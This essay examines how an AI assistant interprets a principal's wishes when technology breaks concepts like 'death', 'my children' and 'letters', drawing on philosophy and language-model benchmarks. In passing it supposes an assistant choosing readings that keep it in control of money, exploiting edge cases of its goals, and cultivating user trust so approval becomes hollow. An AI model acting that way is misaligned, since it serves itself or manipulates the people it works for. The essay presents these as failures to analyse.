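# Interpreting a person's wishes when new technology breaks their concepts

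## What it means for a person's concepts to break down

A person's concept breaks down when nobody can clearly say whether a word in their instruction applies, because features that used to occur together no longer do. New technology is a common cause. A will may leave money to "my children", and a medical directive may take effect at "death", but egg freezing and mechanical ventilation have since changed the facts about birth and dying that the writers relied on. Philosophers of language have discussed this problem as "open texture" since the 1940s, and philosophers of technology now write about "conceptual disruption". AI researchers have described a related problem, in which a machine's model of the world changes and its goals, stated in terms of the old model, no longer fit the new one. Someone, such as a lawyer, a relative or an AI assistant, often still has to act on the old words.

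Suppose a woman called Ana tells her AI assistant, "Run my affairs for me until I die, then divide what is left among my children." She has 900,000 dollars, draws 6,000 a month to live on, and has two children. Ana is the assistant's principal, the person whose wishes it carries out. The instruction is easy to follow when she gives it. Leaving interest aside, her money will last 150 months, and if she died immediately, each child would receive 450,000 dollars.

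Suppose a clinic fertilises eggs Ana stored years ago, and another woman gives birth to the baby. If the baby is one of "my children", each child's share falls to 300,000 dollars. Or suppose Ana has a massive stroke, her brain stops working for good, and a ventilator keeps her heart beating. If she has not died, each further monthly payment of 6,000 dollars reduces each of her two children's shares by 3,000. Or suppose a company scans her brain shortly before her body fails and runs the result as an emulation, a computer model detailed enough to think and act as she would. The emulation asks for its monthly 6,000. If it counts as "me", the assistant should pay, and the money will run out after twelve and a half years, leaving the children nothing.

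### How features come apart

People learn a word such as "death" from cases in which several features occur together. A living person breathes, has a heartbeat and has brain function, and a dead person has none of the three. Three features that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, but until the middle of the twentieth century people met only these two for longer than a few minutes. People could learn the word from those two cases without settling which feature mattered, because a rule about lungs, a rule about hearts and a rule about brains all sort them in the same way. In total, 64 rules do so, since each of the other six combinations could count as alive or dead. Most of the 64 are silly, and some of the combinations may be medically impossible, but several of the rules are sensible, and nobody had any reason to choose among them.

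The ventilator made possible a patient who could not breathe unaided, whose heart was beating, and whose brain had stopped. The sensible rules give different results for that patient. Each rule is a reading, one candidate way of applying the broken word to the new situation. The readings still give the same results for the paradigm cases, which are those the word clearly applied to when the person gave the instruction. Closer attention to Ana's past usage may not help, because all of it concerned cases where the readings give the same result.

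The word "mother" broke down in the same way. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*, which observes that technology can separate the woman who produces the ovum from the one who carries the foetus and the one who rears the baby. Shapiro and Roberts explain the trouble as a failed presupposition. Speakers could assume that one person filled all three roles, with adoptive mothers and stepmothers as familiar exceptions to the third. Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which woman is the real mother, because "the term is not adapted to giving a decision in the new circumstances". But Ana's assistant has money to divide, and if it refused to answer, either the third child would get nothing or the other two would go without their inheritance.

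### Open texture

The idea goes back to "Verifiability", a 1945 symposium paper by Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle who later taught at Oxford. His German phrase was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. William Kneale suggested the English "open texture", according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022). Waismann argued, against other philosophers, that observation could not conclusively verify a statement about ordinary objects, partly because "most of our empirical concepts are not delimited in all possible directions".

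Shapiro and Roberts make the idea precise by saying that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that nothing in the established use of P or the non-linguistic facts determines whether P holds of *a*. Waismann's own examples were fanciful. He imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or could come back from the dead, and asked whether it would be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. He also imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Speakers had defined gold only as precisely as they needed to distinguish it from the substances they knew about.

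Gold is a contentious example because many philosophers, following Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, hold that words for natural kinds refer to whatever underlying nature the familiar samples share, which science then discovers. On this view, gold's atomic number settles Waismann's puzzle, and would have done so in 1945 even if nobody had known the answer. If "death" worked like that, Ana's assistant could leave the matter to biologists. Shapiro and Roberts do not reject the theory, but point out that people also classify things for purposes other than science. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, although botanists group them with oranges. It seems doubtful that Ana meant "my children" as a biological term, and if she did not, a DNA test would be relevant but would not settle who inherits.

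When a new case does turn up, speakers can easily agree on whether the word covers it, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". These changes fix the language, but they help much less with interpreting an earlier instruction. With separate names for the genetic, gestational and rearing mother, the assistant can describe the third child's situation precisely and still not know whether Ana wanted that child to have 300,000 dollars.

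*Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* argues that Waismann failed to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, and that Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had seen, described the phenomenon more precisely. The distinction matters to an assistant. If it doesn't know whether Ana's heart has stopped, it lacks a fact that a phone call to the hospital may supply. But it could know everything about her heart, lungs and brain and still be unable to say whether she has died, because the meaning of "died" doesn't settle her case.

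### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Words always have open texture, but it may never cause anyone trouble. Jeroen Hopster and Guido Löhr study what happens when a technology does cause trouble, and in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (2023) they distinguish three kinds of conceptual disruption.

- In a conceptual gap, people lack a concept for the new thing. Their example is the ventilator patient of the 1960s, whom doctors and families could not confidently call dead or alive. Medicine responded with a new concept, brain death, and with rules about what doctors could do with a patient who met it.
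- In a conceptual overlap, more than one existing concept or conception fits. If a companion robot speaks and behaves exactly like a human lover, a behaviourist will call the relationship love. Someone who thinks love depends on inner feelings and intentions will not.
- In a conceptual misalignment, a concept applies without any difficulty but works against the goals of the people who use it. Here Hopster and Löhr cite critics who objected to talk of AI systems as "digital minds" in a 2023 open letter on pausing AI training. The critics said that such language ascribed agency to the software and so drew responsibility away from the companies that built it.

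The last example is the most debatable, since whether a concept is misaligned depends on whose goals one starts from, and the letter's supporters would be unlikely to accept the critics' description. Still, misalignment is probably the most dangerous of the three for an assistant. Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023) note in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* that people go on using a misaligned concept fluently and may notice the fault only on ethical reflection. Suppose the assistant's records define a child as anyone with half of Ana's DNA. The baby from the stored eggs then qualifies, and nothing prompts the assistant to check, even if Ana had donated those eggs to a stranger and never thought of the baby as family. The word still applies, but because of the same separation of features, it no longer tracks what Ana cared about.

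Hopster and colleagues concede that what one person calls a gap another may call an overlap, and the ventilator is an example. At first there was a contradiction, because a patient on a ventilator could not breathe unaided, which was a mark of death, but had a beating heart, which was a mark of life. Experts then moved the criterion to the brain. This removed the contradiction but left no name for the condition of a dead patient with a heartbeat, and the term "brain death" filled that gap. Some philosophers now prefer the word "conflict" to "overlap", because falling under two concepts is a problem only when the concepts exclude each other. A brown dog, for example, is both brown and a dog without any difficulty.

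The same later work sorts disruptions by level. A new technology may show that a whole conceptual scheme has no place for something, upset a cluster of related concepts, or upset a single concept and then others that depend on it. Ana's emulation would be a disruption of the third kind. It would make it unclear who "me" refers to and, because the instruction runs "until I die", when the children inherit.

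Severity is a separate matter, and means how urgently people need a conceptual change. In a mild disruption, nobody doubts whether the old words apply. When astronomers began to discuss planets around other stars, they agreed that "planet", then defined as a body orbiting the sun, did not apply, and they introduced "exoplanet". In a moderate disruption, people can make do for a while with the concepts they have, as they once approximated privacy with dignity, liberty and confidentiality. In a severe disruption they can't, because the available concepts contradict each other, as "alive" and "dead" do. Severity affects what Ana's assistant can do until the question is settled. For the third child, the assistant can set aside 300,000 dollars. But with Ana on the ventilator, paying for her care treats her as alive and dividing the estate treats her as dead, so a temporary compromise is much harder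 to find.

Hopster and Löhr also argue that after a technological disruption, people mainly want to preserve what their concepts were doing for them. Much philosophical work on concepts aims instead to improve them, for instance by making them fairer or more accurate. Hopster and Löhr have a society's vocabulary in mind, but the point also applies to a single principal. Ana asked for her money to go to certain people, not for a better concept of family, so the money should still go to those people.

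### Vagueness, false belief and change of mind

Many instructions are unclear for other reasons, which call for different responses. The most similar is ordinary vagueness. The phrase "my affairs" is vague because it covers the electricity bill but may or may not cover answering a cousin's letter. Waismann's test for telling the two apart was that "vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot". People who tire of arguing over "tall" can agree that a tall man is at least 1.835 metres, the figure Shapiro and Roberts use. Ana could likewise have told her assistant which letters to answer, because she knew what sort she received, but she could not have ruled on a technology she had never imagined. Shapiro and Roberts decline to say whether open texture is a kind of vagueness, because philosophers use "vague" in too many ways. The answer seems to make no practical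 difference. The assistant's response should depend on whether the principal could have foreseen the kind of case that now needs a decision.

Having a false belief is different from having a concept break down. If a hospital confuses two patients and reports that Ana has died, the assistant may divide her estate by mistake, but "died" has kept its meaning and better information corrects the error. Similarly, in 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. Physicists were uncertain about the measurement, not about what "faster than light" meant, and the cause of the error was a badly attached fibre-optic cable. The distinction is not always this clear, however. Someone who extends Putnam's view to "death" will say that the word always referred to one definite biological event, and that the ventilator only revealed that people didn't know which event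 it was. On that view, much of what looks like concept breakdown is really missing knowledge.

If Ana decides to leave everything to a charity, she has changed her mind. Her old instruction is as clear as ever, but she no longer wants it followed. When her concept breaks down, she may still want exactly what she always wanted. A rough way to tell the difference is to ask her about a paradigm case, such as an ordinary death and the two children she raised. Her answer will be different if she has changed her mind, but if her concept has broken down, she will answer as before and hesitate only over the new case.

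### What the assistant owes Ana

So far the difficulty has come from changes in the world, but it can also come from changes in the assistant. An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to model the world. An ontological shift is a change of ontology after which goals stated in the old categories may be undefined. For example, a religious believer who has organised their life around serving God needs new aims after losing faith. If a machine's goal is a function that assigns a value to every state in its old model, and its new model contains different states, the function assigns those states no value until someone supplies a translation between the models. Peter de Blanc attempted such a translation in 2011. An ontological shift can happen while Ana is healthy and at home. If an assistant comes to model people as patterns of information, with no separate category for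 bodies, its model may have no single item that corresponds to "Ana".

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers the assistant's motives but not its knowledge or skill. Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do whatever H wants, even though it is wrong about what that is.

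By this standard the assistant owes Ana an honest attempt to find out what she wanted and to do it, but it doesn't need the correct theory of death or personal identity. If it kept the ventilator running because that was less trouble, or chose whichever reading of "me" kept it in charge of her money for longest, it would fail her even if that choice turned out to be right. The attempt includes deciding whether to ask her. On Christiano's account, an aligned AI decides whether to ask H a question by weighing how much the decision matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the interruption would be. It can misjudge that too and still be aligned. Ana would probably forgive the interruption if she could still answer, since 450,000 dollars is at stake for each child and the outcome is hard to reverse.

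The apples example is easier than Ana's case in one respect: H really does prefer oranges, so the assistant's guess can be right or wrong. When a concept has broken down, there may be no fact about what the person prefers. Ana may never have wanted anything in particular about emulations, in which case "what Ana wants" may be as unsettled as "me". Christiano's post describes the phrase "what H wants" as even more problematic than "trying", and says that nobody can build an AI that tries to do what H wants without clarifying the phrase. It also treats "solving philosophy" as a separate problem from alignment, though researchers disagree about whether the two can be separated.

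## How often concepts break down, and how to notice it

The more often concepts break down, the more trouble this causes an assistant, and researchers disagree about how often it will happen. Some think that ordinary words will keep breaking down once capable AI systems are in use. Others expect breakdowns to be uncommon, or common but mostly unimportant. Nobody seems to have counted them, so both sides argue mainly from examples.

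### Why it might happen all the time

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that any fixed statement of human values will come to fit the world badly, because the AI system that follows it also changes the world. For example, a system trained to explain its reasoning clearly may later become able to produce clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. It would then be "transparent" in one sense but not another. "Consent" can break down similarly. An assistant has to get its user's approval before doing anything important, but over the years the user comes to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. If the assistant cultivated that trust because trusting users are easier to help, it has their explicit approval but perhaps not their free choice. Spizzirri calls such cases "the normal operating condition" of a capable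 system.

This differs from an ordinary statistical change in the cases a system handles, which newer data can correct. Clicking "I agree" after a year of cultivated trust leaves the same record as clicking it on the first day, so collecting more clicks doesn't help.

Neither distinction is as new as Spizzirri suggests. People gave clear explanations that weren't their real reasons long before computers did, and courts have long set aside gifts that someone obtained by abusing a relationship of trust. AI may create more cases where only one of the two senses applies, but two invented examples can't show how often that happens. Spizzirri also grants that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor, and says it becomes a safety problem in autonomous systems. Ana's assistant, which runs her affairs for years, is closer to an autonomous system.

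One remedy is to keep the specification up to date. Spizzirri thinks this is the right direction, but that current methods only replace one fixed target with a newer one, which the system then optimises against until the next update. This seems less worrying for a single principal than for a company training a model for millions of people, because Ana can correct her assistant in a sentence, as long as she is well enough to speak.

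Stuart Armstrong, who researches how to extend an AI's concepts to new situations, gave a different reason in 2026. He argued that an optimising agent will look for odd cases at the edges of its goals, where it can score highly without producing what anybody wanted. Suppose Ana had asked her assistant to leave her children as much money as possible. Each month sooner that she counts as dead saves 6,000 dollars, so the assistant has a reason to look for doubtful cases of "die", whereas an assistant that only pays her bills might meet one by accident at the end of her life. If Armstrong is right, how often concepts break down depends partly on how hard the assistant is optimising.

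### Why it might be rare, or matter little

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that maximising tends to push concepts towards strange cases, but argues that a concept need only withstand the optimisation that a particular AI actually applies to it. He rejects an assumption he finds in early work on AI alignment, that every concept in an AI's goals must survive unlimited optimisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, argued that nobody could build even a machine that maximised paperclips, because it would end up making borderline paperclips that it classified differently from its designers. An AI that checks its conduct against a concept of honesty, without trying to be as honest as possible, puts much less strain on the concept. However, Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI that can't take a forbidden option may settle on the nearest thing its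 rules permit, which can itself be an edge case.

Carlsmith also thinks that the features that make something an edge case often also make it matter less. Someone who values life may wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. There may be no answer, and even if the pattern counts as alive, it may lack much of what that person valued in living things.

This is persuasive for values that come in degrees, but less so for instructions like Ana's, which attach a fixed result to a category. The baby from her stored eggs may be an unusual case of "my children", but it will need food and schooling like any other child, and it gets either a full share or nothing. The ventilator case is mixed. Ana may care little how long her body lasts once her brain has stopped working, but her children still inherit only once she has died.

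Carlsmith treats manipulation as an exception. Highly capable AI systems will be far better at predicting and steering people's reactions than parents, teachers or advertisers are, so they will constantly face unfamiliar questions about what counts as manipulation. Asking the person may not help, because an AI that can foresee which wording of the question will get a yes and which a no is choosing the answer when it chooses the wording. Spizzirri's example of consent is nearly the same. Both writers therefore seem to accept that at least one important concept will break often and with a lot at stake, but they disagree about how typical that concept is.

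### Instructions, decisions and stakes

Some of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish how many instructions contain a word that could break down, how many decisions depend on that word, and how much is at stake in each decision. Nearly every word has open texture, so nearly every instruction contains a word that could break down. We can infer little from this about how often an assistant will run into trouble.

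Suppose Ana lives for another five years, and her assistant makes twenty payments a month out of her 6,000 dollars. It will have made 1,200 payments by her death, when 540,000 dollars remain. The doubt about the third child affects only the final division of that money, which is one decision in 1,201. But that decision covers 60% of the money she has now, and the third child stands to gain or lose 180,000 dollars. Manipulation, by contrast, could arise in every message the assistant sends Ana, usually with little at stake in any one of them.

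Spizzirri's argument is mostly about how many instructions will use concepts that break down, and Carlsmith's is mostly about the stakes, so both could be right. Armstrong predicts that concepts will break down in more decisions as assistants optimise harder.

Two studies come close to measuring how often concepts break down, though neither set out to. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, and gave them to twelve models. One request was for a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 of the requests, and most models diverged on over 70,000. But the researchers designed the requests to be hard, and a conflict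 between values isn't the same as a word that no longer clearly applies.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to everyday use in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They had a panel of models judge compliance with written rules in 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The models' verdicts became more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules or told the models how to interpret them. If better drafting removes a disagreement, ordinary vagueness probably caused it. Everyday requests may therefore contain a lot of unclear wording but very few concepts that break down, though this is a guess.

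### Telling relevant novelty from the rest

An assistant can't treat every new situation as a breakdown, because almost every situation is new in some way. For example, Ana's bank redesigns its statements, her daughter takes a new surname, and her usual pharmacy closes. Armstrong distinguishes this everyday novelty from the kind that may be relevant to what the person values.

Machine-learning researchers draw a related distinction between covariate shift, where a thing looks different but keeps its correct label, as when handwriting gives way to type, and semantic shift, where something new fits none of the existing labels. The daughter's new surname is a covariate shift. A baby whose genetic mother and birth mother are different women is closer to a semantic shift, at least for an assistant whose only labels are "Ana's child" and "not Ana's child".

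*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why systems that learn from old cases are bad at noticing semantic shifts. Suppose engineers train a classifier to tell cats from dogs and then show it an aeroplane. The classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so it has to divide all of the probability between "cat" and "dog". It has learned only the features that separate the two animals. If the aeroplane shares some of the dog's features, and scores 6 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the classifier will report a 99% probability of a dog. That figure measures only how much better "dog" fits than "cat", so it can be high even when neither label fits.

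Ana's records could mislead an assistant in the same way, because every child in them both carries her DNA and grew up in her house. More records of the same kind won't help. In one experiment, as Li and colleagues gave a classifier more examples of familiar classes, it became more certain and worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

Adding a label for "something else" helped only when the new things resembled the examples under that label. A classifier trained on keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers correctly put bottles and cans under "other", but not hamsters and mice. Larger models with broader training did better, but even the largest had an error of more than 5% that no method relying on its learned features could remove. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 image classifiers that share an architecture but differ in training, and finds that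 accuracy on familiar images is a poor predictor of how well they detect unfamiliar ones.

Across 14 models, Li and colleagues found that the usual confidence-based alarms missed over 60% of unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. At those rates, such a system would raise about 60 false alarms over Ana's 1,200 ordinary payments and would probably miss the one decision that mattered. The researchers also found that training a classifier to give low confidence to odd images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%. It seems better for the assistant to choose what to check according to the stakes. It can pay the electricity bill without checking, but examine the words of the instruction before it does anything large or irreversible, such as dividing the estate.

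### What language models notice

An assistant built on a language model has an advantage over an image classifier because it can describe a case in terms that its instructions never used. It may not do so unprompted.

Armstrong tried a small test on Claude 5 Fable, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The test adapts the story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that the fellow fits the definition. Claude agreed with the second listener. It recognised the reference to Plato and remarked that the first listener should have looked for a plucked bird, but it never considered that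 the fellow might be a plucked bird.

The test consists of one prompt and one answer, and Armstrong admits that the prompt was misleading. Many people would also take "he" to be a man. The test can't show how often models make this mistake, or whether people make it less often. It does show that a model can discuss the standard example of a faulty definition well, yet fail to apply its lesson when the description of a case seems to have settled the question. If a clinic's letter calls the baby "your daughter", an assistant may never consider whether the word applies.

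Larger experiments have found similar results with changes of fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In its leading example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. It tested each scenario with a direct question (does the user still cycle to work?), a request that assumed the old fact (a maintenance plan for the bike they ride daily) and a neutral request (a commuting plan for the week). The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time. When both remarks concerned the same fact, it got 92% of the direct questions right but only 30% of the requests that assumed the old fact. When the change was indirect, as with the leg and the bicycle, those figures fell to 69% and 14%.

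Instructions usually take things for granted. "Divide what is left among my children" presupposes that it is clear who the children are. An assistant that can discuss the concept of a child intelligently when asked may still not point out that this could be unclear.

Routine makes this worse, because a standing instruction like Ana's supplies an obvious next step every month. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took partly finished tasks in three simulated environments, replaced the user's instruction with "xxxx", and told five models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol carried on acting in 81.3% of its responses in a household simulation that involves moving objects around, 36.7% in a science simulation and 94.6% in an online shop. In the household simulation, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next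 step and 28.9% of the time when the situation left a choice open.

An assistant may go ahead even when it has seen the problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was fine to carry out and the other contained a single reason to stop. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and held back properly on 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. They did worst with conflicting evidence, such as a file dated 2024 in its metadata and 2025 in a register, where they got 28% of pairs right. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, the models had already seen it in 74% of their failures. They were no better at holding back when an action would change something than when they only had to report. Newer generations were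 not reliably better at stopping, even where they had become better at completing tasks.

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, asked four models to play 100 dead historical figures and say who was president of the United States in years before and after each figure's death. If the dead can't know about later events, a model should start declining to answer at the year of death. Llama 3.1 declined 18.7% of the questions about later years, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, and the other two under 3%. The researchers concede that answering anyway is also a reasonable way to play the part, so these low rates aren't clearly a fault. It is more telling that refusals by Llama and Claude rose gradually, with no jump at the year of death, because that pattern fits neither interpretation.

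More recent models can often work out the consequences of a broken assumption, but need reminding to do it. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested the assumption that looking at something is harmless, using puzzles in which an agent can go back in time once to change events. Whatever the agent has already read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make it impossible to change the fact it needs to change. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the much older GPT-4o-mini read that record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes, while DeepSeek Flash rarely did. After reading it, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna almost always gave up the change or predicted that it would fail, so they could evidently follow the rule. A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of their mistakes, and the same reminder on every record removed most of them. By analogy, a general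 warning to Ana's assistant that words can stop fitting would probably help less than a check attached to each use of "die" or "my children".

### Signs of a broken word

The clearest sign that a concept has broken down is that two tests people once used interchangeably to decide whether the word applied now give opposite results. To check for this, the assistant can list the tests people used when Ana gave her instruction and apply each one to the new case.

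| Ana's word | New case | Old test it passes | Old test it fails | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "die" | Ana on the ventilator | Brain has stopped for good | Heart has stopped | Whether the children inherit now |
| "my children" | Baby from the stored eggs | Has half of Ana's DNA | Ana gave birth to it | The size of each share |
| "me" | The emulation | Thinks and acts as Ana would | Has Ana's body | Whether to pay it 6,000 dollars a month |
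| "my children" | Daughter with a new surname | Both tests for a child | None | Nothing |

If every reading leads to the same action, the assistant can carry on without deciding which one is right. For example, it might keep paying for Ana's house while the lawyers discuss the baby.

Disagreement among careful readers is another sign that a concept has broken down. Zhang and colleagues stress-tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five broke the specification on 0.7% of the requests that divided them least and 9.7% of those that divided them most, and the researchers traced such cases to contradictions and ambiguities in the specification. The three models that served as judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and their disagreements often came from reading the specification's wording differently. An assistant could likewise give several models an instruction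 and a new case and check whether they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models could all miss a conceptual misalignment, as in the case of the baby from eggs that Ana donated to a stranger.

New compound terms such as "birth mother" and "brain death" are a warning too, because people usually coin them after meeting a case that the plain word didn't settle. A plan that looks unusually good on only one reading also deserves suspicion, since the assistant may have found one of Armstrong's odd edges. Before acting, the assistant can restate the case without the word in question. For example, replacing "your daughter" with "a baby from eggs Ana froze, whom another woman carried and Ana has never met" leaves open whether the baby is Ana's daughter.

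## Finding what a word was doing for the person

Restating a case without the doubtful word shows what is unclear, but the assistant still has to choose a reading. One way is to work out what purpose the word served for the person and pick the reading that still serves that purpose.

Suppose Viktor left his assistant a note: "When I die, burn my letters unread." After his death, the assistant finds a box of paper letters. It also learns that his brother gave a company fifteen years of Viktor's emails and text messages, which the company used to train a chatbot that writes like Viktor. The assistant can easily burn the box, but it is harder to say whether the messages are "letters", whether software that processed them has "read" them, and whether deleting them would be enough if the chatbot survived.

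*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) describes one such chatbot, which Eugenia Kuyda made in 2016 from the text messages of Roman Mazurenko, a friend who had died in an accident. The law gives the assistant little help, because the European Union's data protection regulation does not cover the dead and, according to *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025), a "digital right to be dead" is still not legally recognized.

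### Taking the features apart

When Viktor's letters existed only on paper, burning them did several things at once. It stopped anyone from learning what they said, it stopped anyone from using his words in ways he hadn't chosen, and it spared his family anything painful they might have found. The note could therefore have been about secrecy, dignity or the family, and Viktor never had to say which. The assistant can try to find out in four steps:

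1. List the features that occurred together in the paradigm case.
2. Imagine cases that each lack one of those features but are otherwise the same.
3. Ask of each case whether the person would still have wanted the same thing.
4. Keep the reading that protects the features whose removal would have changed the wish.

The table shows whether each purpose would still have given Viktor a reason to have his letters burned.

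| Imagined case | Secrecy | Dignity | Sparing the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the letters is already public | No | Yes | Yes |
| The ink vanishes after one reading, so nobody can quote or imitate him | Yes | No | Yes |
| All his relatives have died | Yes | Yes | No |

Sometimes a person has faced a situation close to the imagined one, and what they did then is better evidence than a guess. Suppose the letters were about Viktor's debts and an affair, and he told a newspaper about both but renewed his note to burn the letters a week later. He evidently wanted them burned even when they held few secrets.

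Secrecy may still have mattered to him, because he may have had two reasons, each sufficient on its own. If so, his wish would stay the same if either the secrets or the threat to his dignity were removed, because the other reason would remain. The test would then wrongly suggest that neither mattered. To avoid this, the assistant should also imagine cases that keep one feature and remove the others, such as letters full of secrets, in vanishing ink, left by a man with no living relatives. If he would have wanted those burned too, secrecy alone was enough. With three features, removing each one in turn and keeping each one in turn covers all six partial combinations. With ten features, it covers only 20 of 1,022, so the method works best on a short list.

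The choice of reading affects which safeguards would work. Spitale and Germani consider a rule that avatars of the dead may say only things drawn from the person's recorded words. That would stop the chatbot from inventing opinions for Viktor, but the chatbot could still repeat his secrets. A chatbot that copied his style and left out every private fact would keep his secrets but could invent opinions for him. They also suggest letting families veto what a chatbot produces, which suits an instruction meant to protect the family but does little for a man who was hiding something from them.

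The assistant also has to decide how broadly to state the purpose. "He wanted his family to be happy" is probably true, but it would justify keeping the chatbot or almost anything else. A useful statement of purpose should explain why Viktor asked for the letters to be burned rather than locked away.

### Words as parts of a machine

Philosophers call the deliberate revision of concepts "conceptual engineering", and some use a similar procedure for a whole society's vocabulary. Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, extracts four questions from published cases: how people currently understand the concept, what functions it serves, where it fails to serve those functions, and what new understanding would serve them better.

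One case is about control of self-driving cars. Control usually means being able to causally influence an outcome. People want the concept to help reduce risks to others and show who is responsible, and Herman Veluwenkamp argues that the usual understanding serves these purposes badly when software does the driving. The proposed replacement, "meaningful human control", requires that the car respond to a person's reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to a human. Van de Poel suggests also trying out the new concept and then adjusting it.

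The hardest of the four questions is usually what functions the word serves. Thomasson, in *A Pragmatic Method for Conceptual Ethics*, compares answering it to reverse engineering. Mechanics should find out what an engine part does before they remove it. A word's history can help, but it isn't always available. An analyst who finds malware may not know who wrote it or why, and has to start from what it can do. Thomasson asks what people couldn't do, or couldn't do as well, without the word. For Viktor's note, the assistant can ask what would have happened if he had never written it. His brother would probably have read the letters and decided which to keep, so one function of the note was to take that decision away from him.

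Herman Cappelen, another philosopher of language, doubts that words have purposes. He thinks "salmon" is useful for talking about salmon, and that people do too many things with the word for anyone to say much more. Thomasson replies that dogs do many things with their mouths, but biologists can still say what a dog's mouth is for. Even if Cappelen is right about "salmon", his objection seems weak when applied to instructions, because people give instructions to bring something about.

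Thomasson also allows functions that nobody intended, as a heart has a function although nobody designed it. An assistant interpreting one person's wishes should be careful with such functions, because it owes that person an attempt to do what he wanted. Burning the letters might have kept the peace between Viktor's brother and sister without Viktor ever having thought of it. That would have been a good effect, but it should count for less than the purposes he had, unless there is reason to think he would have adopted it as his own.

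### Preserving a concept or improving it

Hopster and Löhr say that people revise disrupted concepts mainly to preserve their function. On their view, the revised concept is better than the confused one it replaces, but it need not be better than the concept people had before the technology arrived. By this standard, the assistant succeeds if Viktor's note does what it would have done when all his letters were on paper. It may not succeed completely, because the company could have copies that nobody can trace.

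Others think revision should improve a concept. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, asks what legitimate purposes these concepts could serve, and proposes to define gender by social position because doing so would help people identify and fight injustice. On this approach, ordinary usage matters but doesn't settle the definition. An assistant that treated Viktor's note this way might decide that comforting mourners matters more than protecting a dead man's correspondence. It could then read "letters" as "letters on paper" and leave the chatbot running.

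That seems wrong, mainly because a philosopher who proposes a new definition of gender has to persuade readers, who can refuse it, while Viktor can't refuse his assistant's definition of "letters".

In many cases the two approaches give the same result. In Thomasson's example, if the concept of marriage serves to mark out close relationships for legal protection, then extending it to same-sex couples preserves that function and serves it better. Haslanger likewise thinks a change of meaning is easier to justify when a term's central functions stay the same. Extending "letters" to emails would change what the word covers, but the note would still serve its original purpose.

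The approaches give different answers when the old function was itself objectionable. Suppose the letters prove that Viktor cheated his sister out of an inheritance. If the assistant preserves the function of secrecy, it helps to hide the fraud. A reviser who wants to improve the concept has a reason to look for a reading of "letters" that leaves the evidence intact. It would be more honest for the assistant to refuse to burn the evidence, and say why, than to claim that incriminating letters were never "letters". Dror, in *What's Wrong With "Conceptual Amelioration"?*, warns that attention to the meanings of concepts can distract from arguments about justice. This looks like an example, since the sister's claim to her money doesn't depend on the definition of a letter.

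Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, makes the disagreement look less general by giving each reason for revision its own test of success. A revision should remove paradoxes if the concept produces them, interrupt harmful inferences if the word encourages them, as a racial slur does, and restore the concept's function if it has lost it. Viktor's note no longer serves its function, so preservation is the right aim here, whatever the right aim is for gender.

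### Is the answer there to be discovered?

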